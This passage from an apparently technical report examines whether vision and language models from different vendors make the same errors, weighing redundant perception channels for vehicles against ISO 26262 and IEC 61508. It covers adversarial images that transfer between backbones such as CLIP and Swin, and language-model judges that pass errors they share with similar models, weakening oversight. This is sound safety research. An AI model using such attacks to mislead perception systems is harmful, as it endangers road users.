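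Calling the same model again to check its answer is therefore of limited use. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a model clicked on the wrong place in an image, a second call repeated 64 to 83% of the errors. It recommends checking with a different model instead. But in one comparison where both checks accepted the same share of answers, using a different model lowered the miss rate by only 0 to 1.5 percentage points.

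Some measures of overlap rise when models become less accurate, even if their errors are unrelated. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compared 14 models by dividing the number of examples that two models both failed by the number that at least one failed. The average was 0.17 on clean inputs and 0.49 under the strongest corruption. This increase alone doesn't show that corruption makes the models' errors more alike. If two models have the same error rate p and unrelated errors, the score equals p/(2 − p), so an increase in the error rate from 29% to 66% would raise it from 0.17 to 0.49. Joint failures would still rise from 8% to 43% of inputs, but κ would stay at zero.

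Wrong labels can also inflate the overlap. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the images on which models fail contain a disproportionate number of labelling errors. If a test set labels a photograph of a van as a bus, two models that correctly recognise the van both count as wrong. Suppose two channels each make 80 real errors in 10,000 frames, 10 of them shared, and the test set has 20 wrong labels on other frames. If both channels answer those 20 frames correctly, the test will record 30 joint errors instead of 10. People therefore need to check the images that both channels fail. The labelling rule that hid a half-covered pedestrian had the opposite effect, because it removed shared errors from the count.

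Even with good labels, small differences in κ may be due to chance. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with human observers. They repeatedly resampled the original trials and recalculated κ to see how much it varied. Many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. A buyer who finds a κ of 0.40 for one pair of developers and 0.45 for another should run the same check before preferring either.

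A fair test of developers would also match the models' accuracies. *Hard or Mislabeled?* lists OpenAI CLIP models with ImageNet accuracies from 59.7 to 75.5%, so two models from one developer can have a low κ because one is less accurate. The paper also lists two ViT-L/14 models with nearly equal accuracies, OpenAI's CLIP at 75.5% and a LAION model at 75.3%. Comparing their errors would come close to isolating the effect of changing the training data, although the two datasets are not fully independent because LAION used CLIP to filter its data.

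### Nine visual patterns that five developers' models miss

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), whose overall scores helped to compare CLIP with EVA, also shows that models from different developers can share a specific weakness. It used pairs of images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in OpenAI's CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The researchers wrote simple questions about the differences between the images, such as which way a dog is facing, and human participants answered 95.7% of them correctly.

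The table shows one model from each developer, with its scores on each of the nine visual patterns that the researchers identified with GPT-4's help.

| Pairs passed, out of 15 | CLIP, OpenAI | SigLIP, Google | DFN, Apple | MetaCLIP, Meta | EVA-02, Beijing Academy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| State and condition | 3 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
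| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Position and context | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Colour and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Structure | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Written text | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| All 135 pairs | 19% | 38% | 39% | 24% | 33% |

Larger models and more training data improved scores on only two patterns, colour and state. ImageNet accuracy predicted these scores poorly, so a buyer could choose two excellent classifiers that both perform poorly at identifying which way something is facing.

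The study gives scores for each model but not for combinations of models, so we can only work out a range for how often the two best, Google's SigLIP and Apple's DFN, fail together. On written text, SigLIP failed 12 of the 15 pairs and DFN failed 13, so both failed at least 10 of the same pairs. Adding up the limits for each pattern gives between 41 and 78 shared failures among the 135 pairs. We would expect about 55 if the failures were unrelated within each pattern. Using both models therefore gives some protection here, but even in the best case both fail on nearly a third of the pairs.

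The researchers chose only image pairs that OpenAI's CLIP confused, so its low score was almost guaranteed, and the other developers' advantage over it is probably exaggerated. The pairs also don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use. DINOv2 might score much worse on a benchmark of images that it confuses and CLIP separates.

DINOv2, which was trained with a different objective, separated every pair. The researchers also mixed its features into a vision–language model that had relied on CLIP. As the share of DINOv2 features rose, the model answered more of the visual questions correctly but became worse at following instructions. When the share passed three quarters, the gain on the visual questions shrank too. A redundant system could avoid this tradeoff by giving each backbone its own readout.

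Other tests of caption-trained models suggest that some weaknesses vary by developer. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed the object, colour or number in a caption and checked whether each model still preferred the original. OpenAI's CLIP did so for 83% of object changes, 66% of colour changes and 95% of number changes. An EVA model, whose lineage includes CLIP, scored similarly, at 87%, 75% and 95%. Google's original SigLIP scored between 46% and 49% on all three.

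The SigLIP result probably doesn't reflect what the model can see. A larger SigLIP model classifies 82% of ImageNet photographs correctly by the same method of matching images with text, which would be hard if it confused the names of objects. The captions or the set-up may have suited SigLIP badly. If so, much of the apparent difference between developers comes from how the test extracts information from the features, which is also the main problem with left and right.

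### Why ten encoders fail to tell left from right

In November 2026, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested ten encoders that had all learned from captions, and none could use a caption to tell left from right. In one version of the test, the encoders had to match a caption to either a photograph of two objects or its mirror image, and the caption was true of only one. After correction for a general preference for unmirrored photographs, the encoders scored between 47 and 51%.

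The features still contained the missing information. To isolate it, the researchers subtracted the features of the mirror image from those of the original and halved the result. This cancels whatever the two images share, such as the identity of the objects, and leaves the part that can distinguish left from right. A simple classifier identified the arrangement from this remainder in 77 to 99% of cases, which was better than it did with the full features.

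Because the backbone and the photographs were the same in both tests, the failure must lie in how the caption test uses the features. That test takes the inner product of the image's features and the caption's features. Changing "left" to "right" alters the caption's features in a direction almost perpendicular to the one in which the image's features change. The inner product of perpendicular directions is zero, so the score hardly changes. A search for better wording, covering a million captions for each encoder, left nine of the ten encoders near chance. The tenth, a convolutional model, reached about 68%.

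*Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that some scoring rules can't succeed however well the backbone is trained. A rule that checks only which words match which parts of the image gives "the dog is left of the sofa" and "the sofa is left of the dog" the same score, because they contain the same words. The proof doesn't cover the usual CLIP and SigLIP scores, because they respond to word order, but they were still right only about half the time on left and right, as was a version of CLIP with extra training on word order. When the researchers located the two objects in the frozen features and compared their positions, they recovered much of the missing information.

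Backbones usually pool their patch features into a single vector. On artificial images of two objects against a plain background, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that the pooled vector almost always showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. But for nine of the ten encoders, it didn't show which object was on which side. Pooling had removed that information, which was still present in the patch features.

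This is fairly good news for a vehicle maker, because its own readouts don't need to compare images with captions and would normally use patch features to locate pedestrians anyway.

Training a readout doesn't guarantee that it will use the backbone's information properly. The researchers trained 30 small readouts on 47,000 artificial images. The readouts scored 98 to 100% on new images of the same kind, but 29 of them scored between 45 and 59% on real photographs. An untrained, fixed rule that calculated the objects' positions did better on all ten encoders. If a maker trained both readouts on the same narrow set of scenes, both might fail on other scenes even though both backbones contained the necessary information.

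A similar problem affects models that answer by choosing the more plausible description. Li and colleagues tested such models on pairs of captions that swap who is doing what to whom. Qwen3.6 chose the right caption 94.0% of the time with the matching image and 88.4% of the time with an unrelated one, so most of its score came from the plausibility of the captions. Two channels that rely on plausibility in this way could both misread a person pushing a car, whichever backbones they used.

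*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes six cases in which three separately trained vision–language models confidently gave the same wrong answer. The models ignored the relevant part of the image, although their vision encoders had registered it. The researchers picked these cases because all three models failed, so the cases show that such errors occur but not how often.

Models can share a weakness without making the same errors. Two models that guess independently between left and right both score at chance, but they are both wrong on only 25% of images, and their κ is zero. Ten scores near 50% therefore show that the ten encoders have the same limitation when used with captions. Finding out whether they fail on the same photographs would require comparing their answers image by image.

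### Why an image altered for one backbone can mislead another

The difficult images discussed so far were natural, or at least not aimed at a particular model. In an adversarial image, an attacker has made a small change, often too small for a person to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. The same change sometimes misleads other models that the attacker never examined.

Small pixel changes that mislead one model can also mislead another when both are sensitive to the same faint patterns. A model's decision depends on a score, and each small change to a pixel shifts that score slightly. If thousands of changes shift it in the same direction, the combined effect can be large even though the picture looks the same. A second model that responds to many of the same patterns will be pushed in a similar direction, even if its features are arranged differently.

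For small changes, a rough formula describes the effect on channel B of an alteration that pushes channel A's score as hard as possible:

change in B's score ≈ (B's sensitivity / A's sensitivity) · cos θ · change in A's score

Here θ is the angle between the directions in pixel space to which the two scores are most sensitive. If the channels are equally sensitive, cos θ is 0.3, and the alteration lowers A's score by 10, then B's score falls by about 3. That changes B's answer only if its score was less than 3 above the threshold, so some altered images mislead both channels and others only one.

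The formula also explains why the effect can be stronger in one direction than the other. If B is less sensitive than A, or usually classifies images by a wider margin, images altered for A may rarely mislead B while images altered for B often mislead A.

### Transfer between CLIP, Swin and DINOv2

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) measured this transfer between three backbones: OpenAI's CLIP, Meta's DINOv2 and Microsoft's Swin. Each backbone fed a small readout trained to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. The table shows how often altered images misled each system, counting only images it had classified correctly before they were altered.

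| Image altered for | CLIP misled | Swin misled | DINOv2 misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | about 56% | 8–10% |
| Swin | about 56% | 99% | 8–10% |
| DINOv2 | 31% | 28% | 56% |

CLIP and Swin would be a poor pair against this kind of attack, despite coming from different developers. An image altered to mislead either model also misled the other more than half the time.

CLIP and DINOv2 did better, but how much better depends on which one the attacker targets. Images altered to fool CLIP misled DINOv2 at most 10% of the time, whereas those altered to fool DINOv2 misled CLIP 31% of the time. The higher figure matters more because an attacker can choose the more effective direction. An attacker who knows both backbones could also target both at once, and these transfer rates don't measure how well a pair would resist that.

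Part of DINOv2's advantage is that it was hard to mislead at all, since even images altered specifically to fool it did so only 56% of the time. Musso and colleagues attribute this to its training and to a design feature that suppresses unusually large values, but they didn't test the two explanations separately. They also suggest that CLIP and Swin share weaknesses because their training objectives are similar, which is doubtful because CLIP learned from captions and Swin models usually learn from labels.

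The figures may not carry over to driving, because distinguishing a photograph from a generated image can depend on faint traces that small alterations disturb, while a pedestrian's shape is visible across many pixels. The experiment also can't show how much of the difference comes from the developer, because it includes only three backbones, which also differ in objective and architecture.

### Transfer within and between families of models

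Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, compared 18 backbones trained only on images. They tested classification and segmentation, in which a model labels every part of an image. They found that attacks made against one backbone seldom worked on another, with no clear pattern in where they did. Attacks transferred more often between models of different sizes in the same family, but even then they often failed.

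Meta researchers developed most of the training methods in that comparison, so two backbones can resist each other's altered images even if they come from the same developer. However, *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) found that a single faint pattern, added to many different photographs, could mislead a range of CLIP encoders, which are trained on captions, and the vision–language models built on them. This fits with the finding that caption-trained models form the most similar group, although the researchers designed the pattern to work on many encoders at once. Using two caption-trained backbones from different developers may therefore offer little protection against shared failures.

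Changing the weights of a public backbone can help more. Pulfer and colleagues altered images to mislead three public backbones, then tested the same images on fine-tuned versions of those backbones. Light fine-tuning keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, while full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights.

| Accuracy on images altered for the public version | No fine-tuning | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
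|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

If a vehicle maker leaves a public backbone unchanged, anyone can study most of the channel, and light fine-tuning adds little protection. Full fine-tuning gave much more protection in this test, but the test used only ten easily distinguished classes and assumed that the attacker had no access to the fine-tuned version.

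### Natural and deliberate failures need separate tests

A model can remain accurate on images with ordinary damage and still fail on images deliberately altered to cause errors. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, a classifier built on a small DINOv2 model was 96.3% accurate on clean images, 94.5% on heavily blurred ones and 95.8% on strongly compressed ones, but 0% on deliberately altered ones.

Two models that make different errors on natural photographs may still be fooled by the same altered images. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' study, a caption-trained and a label-trained model complemented each other best on natural photographs. In Musso and colleagues' study, altered images transferred most between CLIP and Swin, which were also trained on captions and labels respectively. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they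 are a reason not to infer one kind of diversity from the other. Two backbones might also share natural errors but few adversarial ones, for example if both missed pedestrians in dark clothes but were sensitive to quite different pixel patterns.

The two risks must also be calculated differently. The joint failure probability is an average over the frames a vehicle is likely to meet, so a rare kind of failure contributes little to it. An attacker chooses frames deliberately and can keep using the one alteration that works. Many alterations are fragile, however. Pulfer and colleagues note that theirs no longer work reliably after simple changes such as resizing or flipping the image, so a result on stored image files may overstate the danger to a camera on a moving vehicle.

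## Do language models from different vendors make the same errors?

Researchers have directly compared different vendors' language models far more often than their vision backbones, partly because many language models can answer the same questions. The results matter here because perception systems increasingly include vision-language models, which contain a language model. Some of these studies also distinguish changing the model from changing the vendor, which the image studies do not.

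### How often do two models choose the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's with 349 models and Helm with 71. For each pair of models, the paper took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
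|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models chose among wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

In the most extreme case Kim and colleagues describe, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

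Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more attractive than others. Suppose two unrelated models each pick the most attractive of three wrong options 70% of the time and otherwise choose randomly between the other two. They would agree on about 54% of their shared errors, not far below the Helm average. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often one that looked attractive.

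This way of counting doesn't work for hazard detectors, because two detectors that both miss a pedestrian always agree. It also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which is what a vehicle maker most needs to know.

### Do more accurate models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. According to their regression, when two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models do. On HuggingFace the difference is about 5 points.

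*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports a similar trend using CAPA, a measure that extends error consistency in two ways. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its final choice. Like κ, it compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. For two models that put an average probability of 0.7 on the right answer to four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

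Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The models' errors were more similar in the more accurate groups, as measured by CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and they conclude that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

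Wrong labels might explain more of it, because two models that both answer correctly can appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong. If 3% of a test's answer key is wrong, those questions make up at most 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 30% for a model that scores 90%.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend for computer programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and checked the programs' outputs against those of human-written solutions. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones had in common. Programming problems also don't come with a list of plausible wrong answers, as multiple-choice questions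 do. The claim that better models share more errors is therefore well supported for multiple-choice questions but not in general.

### Errors in forecasts and estimates

Numerical answers avoid the problem of tempting options but introduce another problem. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

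The correlation of 0.77 is much weaker evidence of a shared bias than it appears, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked every probability at random between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. The outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's guesses a variance of 1/12, and 0.25/(0.25 + 1/12) = 0.75. Spiro's models forecast better than chance, so their errors are not random in this way, but the correlation can't by itself show that they share a bias. Better evidence is that all three overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Kim and colleagues' test on résumés has a similar weakness, because they asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted jobs and then correlated the models' departures from one shared human rating.

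In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) corrected for part of this problem. They asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly. Every model guessed too high on small quantities and too low on large ones, which alone would make the errors correlate. After they removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. They also flagged the answers to 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' mean error by only about 5%, so bad labels were not the main cause.

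### When one model checks another

Shared errors also distort tests in which a language model grades the answers. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models, whose right answers it sometimes marked wrong.

Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

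A vehicle maker could run into this problem by using a vision-language model to label test frames. If the model misses the same objects as the perception channels, the test could fail to record the channels' errors. A shared labelling rule can hide errors in the same way.

### Is it the model or the vendor that matters?

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the two changes separately. They gave pairs of AI agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy, and marked the results with fixed code rather than another model. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran another copy of Mistral Small, or a smaller Mistral model, or Google's Gemma 3. Each pair did 6,000 tasks.

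| Second agent | Both fail | Only first fails | Only second fails | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 0.92 |
| Different model, same vendor | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 0.73 |
| Different model, different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 0.82 |

κ, calculated from the counts, is lower for the two Mistral models mainly because the smaller one failed so often on its own, so the lower value is weak evidence for staying with one vendor. The smaller model succeeded on only 3% of the tasks that the first agent failed, compared with 8% for a second copy of the first agent's model and 13% for Gemma.

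To separate shared failures from differences in ability, Bhardwaj and colleagues compared odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of the same model, 130 for two different Mistral models and 107 for models from different vendors. The drop from 780 to 130 is far larger than chance would produce, but the drop from 130 to 107 is not.

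In these tasks the first agent handed its work to the second, so it may have passed on some of its failures. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore tried two arrangements in which the agents worked separately. Here too, changing the model made a clear difference. Changing the vendor as well lowered the odds ratio by a further factor of about 1.6 in both arrangements, but only one of those drops was statistically significant, and barely so. A small vendor effect is therefore possible. The experiment also used only one small model in each role, so the results might differ with another model from Mistral or Google.

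Larger comparisons also suggest that models from the same vendor make slightly more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, two models that were both wrong agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the errors of 15 models had an average correlation of 0.53 within a vendor and 0.46 across vendors on a mix of mostly easy tests. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect any difference between models of the same family and other models.

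### Mixing models, programming languages and prompts

Nogueira and colleagues varied the programming language and the prompt as well as the model. They grouped the programs in threes, took a majority vote in each group, and measured each group's improvement as a fraction of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

| What the group shared or mixed | Gain achieved when shared | Gain achieved when mixed |
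|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, but even mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain. Reliability rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.91 with a vote of five.

The choice of models mattered more than whether they came from different vendors. Nogueira and colleagues scored how far two models' shared failures exceeded chance. The score was 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku with a DeepSeek model. The most reliable pair, two OpenAI models, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the better model alone.

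The average score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values. Part of that rise occurred because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many extreme ones. As ordinary correlations, the figures are roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a smaller but still unwelcome increase.

Programs that failed in different ways sometimes had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. With different test inputs, these programs might have failed together.

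### Predicting shared errors from unrelated prompts

Since the vendor's name is a poor guide to which models share errors, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed pairs of answers to the same prompt, first separately and then joined, because texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They corrected for the length of the texts and the characters they contained by repeating the process with the contents shuffled.

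Pairs of models whose answers had less in common by the compression measure were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The link was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity in meaning, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after a control for the compression measure.

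The measure was still somewhat useful for choosing models. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models with varied answers and compared them with equally accurate groups. Under a majority vote, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the others gave 12.7. A buyer could apply the method without labelled test data, but it compares written text, so it would have to be adapted for models that output only features or detections.

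### The Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents

The students who wrote missile-defence programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several vendors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agents wrote programs in three languages, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the same kind of entry test as the students' programs. The study then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

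At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made errors on the same geometric problem, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that would cover them.

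Using different agent systems somewhat reduced the overlap in failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 from the same system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 from different systems (55%). The share of pairs with no more overlap than chance was 12% for the same system and 32% for different systems.

The researchers also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One very bad program accounts for much of this improvement, because the other two programs in a group can outvote it. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and without it the single-program average would have been 173.

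Voting was much less useful against the shared mistake. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times. Most groups therefore either avoided the shared mistake or failed on nearly every input that triggered it. More than half of the individual programs also never failed, including all eleven written by OpenAI's Codex, so choosing one good program would have worked better than choosing three at random.

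### When a whole pool of models fails together

With three or more models, how often each pair fails together does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and each pair shares 20 errors. All three could fail together on 20 questions or on none.

| | Shared errors fall on the same questions | Shared errors fall on different questions |
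|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 60 |
| Exactly one wrong | 240 | 180 |
| None wrong | 740 | 760 |

Every pair of models has the same κ in both columns, but a third model corrects none of the shared errors in the left column and all of them in the right column.

Chen found that real models resemble the left column more than their pairwise correlations suggest. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3%, or seven to eight problems.

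His explanation is that some problems defeat every model. If a share π of the problems does so, and each model otherwise fails independently with probability α, then m models all fail at a rate of

π + (1 − π) · αᵐ

With π at 5% and α at 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of problems and five all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%, because every model fails on that 5%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty of those problems is 1. The standard model assumes that difficulty varies smoothly and that each language model has some chance of solving every problem, so a large enough pool would eventually solve any of them. The two accounts predict the same rate for pairs but increasingly different rates as the pool grows. When Chen drew random pools of different sizes, the observed rate matched the prediction of a simple version of the standard model for pairs and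 was about 2.5 times the prediction for all 67 models.

The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1%. Someone would also need to check the answer key for errors on those 17. But Chen found similar excesses on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming problems, where all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63.

The effect nearly vanished on multiple-choice questions, probably because of lucky guesses. If ten models each guess independently among four options, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Chen tested this by asking the same 79 science questions with and without options. All the models failed on 10 of the questions without options, but on none with options.

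### What carries over to image perception

The results apply most directly to two channels that both use vision-language models. Even if their image encoders differ, such channels can share errors that come from the language part. For example, both may pick the more plausible description regardless of what the image shows. Using language models from different vendors therefore gives little reason to expect different mistakes, and two models from the same vendor might even make a better pair.

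The figures themselves don't carry over to perception. Test writers choose hard questions, and many of the models got a third or more of them wrong, whereas a usable pedestrian detector misses very few pedestrians on an ordinary road. Darkness, glare and blur in camera images can also affect both channels at once, while language models receive each question exactly as written. On the other hand, vision backbones differ more in their training objectives than large language models, nearly all of which begin by learning to predict text.

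Hard questions are a confound when measuring how alike two vendors' models are, because even dissimilar models can both fail on questions that are hard for any model. But a vehicle maker who wants to know how often both channels fail should keep the hard frames in, as long as they are as common in the test as on the road. In either case, evaluators should correct wrong labels and report differences in ability.

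Chen's result about large pools matters only to a maker considering three or more channels, because in a two-channel system the pair's joint failures are the system's failures. His comparison of question formats is relevant to any number of channels. A yes-or-no detector that finds no sign of a pedestrian reports an empty road, so all detectors that miss the same pedestrian make the same error. This differs from a multiple-choice test with two options, where a model that guesses at random is still right half the time.

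## What evidence would justify counting two vendors' channels as diverse?

A vehicle maker usually has to convince an assessor or regulator that the vehicle is safe with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. If the safety case counts two channels as diverse, the maker can accept less reliable channels, or test each one less, than if the vehicle depended on a single channel. Safety standards have long set conditions for relaxing requirements in this way, but mostly for electronics and conventional software.

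### What the automotive standards require

ISO 26262 is the main standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who use it give each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. They may split a strict requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower level, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. To check this, they do a dependent failure analysis. According to *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, a guide from the safety certification company exida, they look for a single event or cause that could violate a safety goal by affecting elements that should be independent.

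ISO (2018) includes this analysis in Part 9 of ISO 26262, which covers only hazards from malfunctions and excludes "nominal performance". A network that misses a pedestrian in dark clothes may have no malfunction, because it is computing exactly the function it learned. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe a related difficulty from their work on BMW's first approved "eyes-off" driving system. The standard expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, but a perception system will always miss some objects.

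ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of perception and decision-making. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to machine learning, with more emphasis on data and tools. Werling and colleagues find that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 adequately explains how to turn a risk limit for a highly automated vehicle into performance targets for its components. ISO 21448 suggests doing this but is vague about the method, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done. A maker therefore can't use either to work out how much safety a second channel adds. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a design, so the maker still has to supply the argument for diversity.

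Several papers have tried to apply ISO 26262 to neural networks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) interprets software diversity as using different kinds of model or different training data. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends three or more redundant components, each with a different model, training data and development team. Buying from a second vendor guarantees a different team, but not a different model or different training data.

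Neither of these papers, nor ISO's summary, mentions shared pretraining. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applied a dependent failure analysis to two networks and identified the camera that fed them both as the shared cause. Dependent failure analysis is broad enough to include other causes. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist from an open-source vehicle software project, starts with shared resources and lets engineers add to the list. An engineer could add a shared web archive, filter or teacher model, but could also leave these out and complete the analysis without considering whether the backbones learned the same errors.

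### The beta factor and its checklist

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, offers a way to put a number on dependence. The beta factor, β, is the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause. If each unit fails at a rate λ, then

common-cause failure rate = β · λ

independent failure rate = (1 − β) · λ

For example, if each of two units fails once in 10,000 hours and β is 10%, a common cause disables both about once in 100,000 hours.

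Engineers seldom have enough failure records to measure β, so they estimate it from a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the checklist in IEC 61508, which has 37 questions about eight kinds of defence. An engineer might have to say whether the channels' signal cables run separately, whether their circuits are on separate boards, and whether the maintenance staff are trained in common-cause failures. The answers earn points, and a better score gives a lower β.

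Govardhan Rao and colleagues added 33 questions of their own. One question in the combined list is whether the devices have different electrical designs, with "different manufacturers (not re-badged)" as an example. A different supplier can therefore be evidence of diversity in hardware, provided the product itself is different. Two perception products that both run OpenAI's CLIP would fail this condition. EVA would be harder to classify because it has its own weights but learned many of its distinctions by imitating CLIP.

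### Why a hardware beta factor doesn't describe learned errors

In the earlier table, whose numbers are invented, each channel misses 100 of 10,000 hazard frames, including 30 that both miss. Jones says that typically a tenth of failures have a common cause. A maker who applied that figure to these channels would expect 10 joint misses instead of 30. Answers to questions about cables or circuit boards would not have revealed such a difference.

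IEC (2010) describes the method as a way to quantify "hardware-related" common-cause failures, so it was never meant for this purpose. The draft of the next edition, IEC (2025), keeps that wording and adds methods for components on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors. It also gives guidance on estimating failure rates from field data with confidence intervals, which is closer to what is needed for learned errors.

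Hardware units often fail at different times even under the same stress, so a diagnostic test may find the first failure before the second occurs. The IEC method gives credit for such tests. A learned error, by contrast, is present from the day the network is installed and appears whenever an image triggers it. The network then reports an empty road, usually without any sign of a fault, and if the other channel has the same weakness, both fail at the same time.

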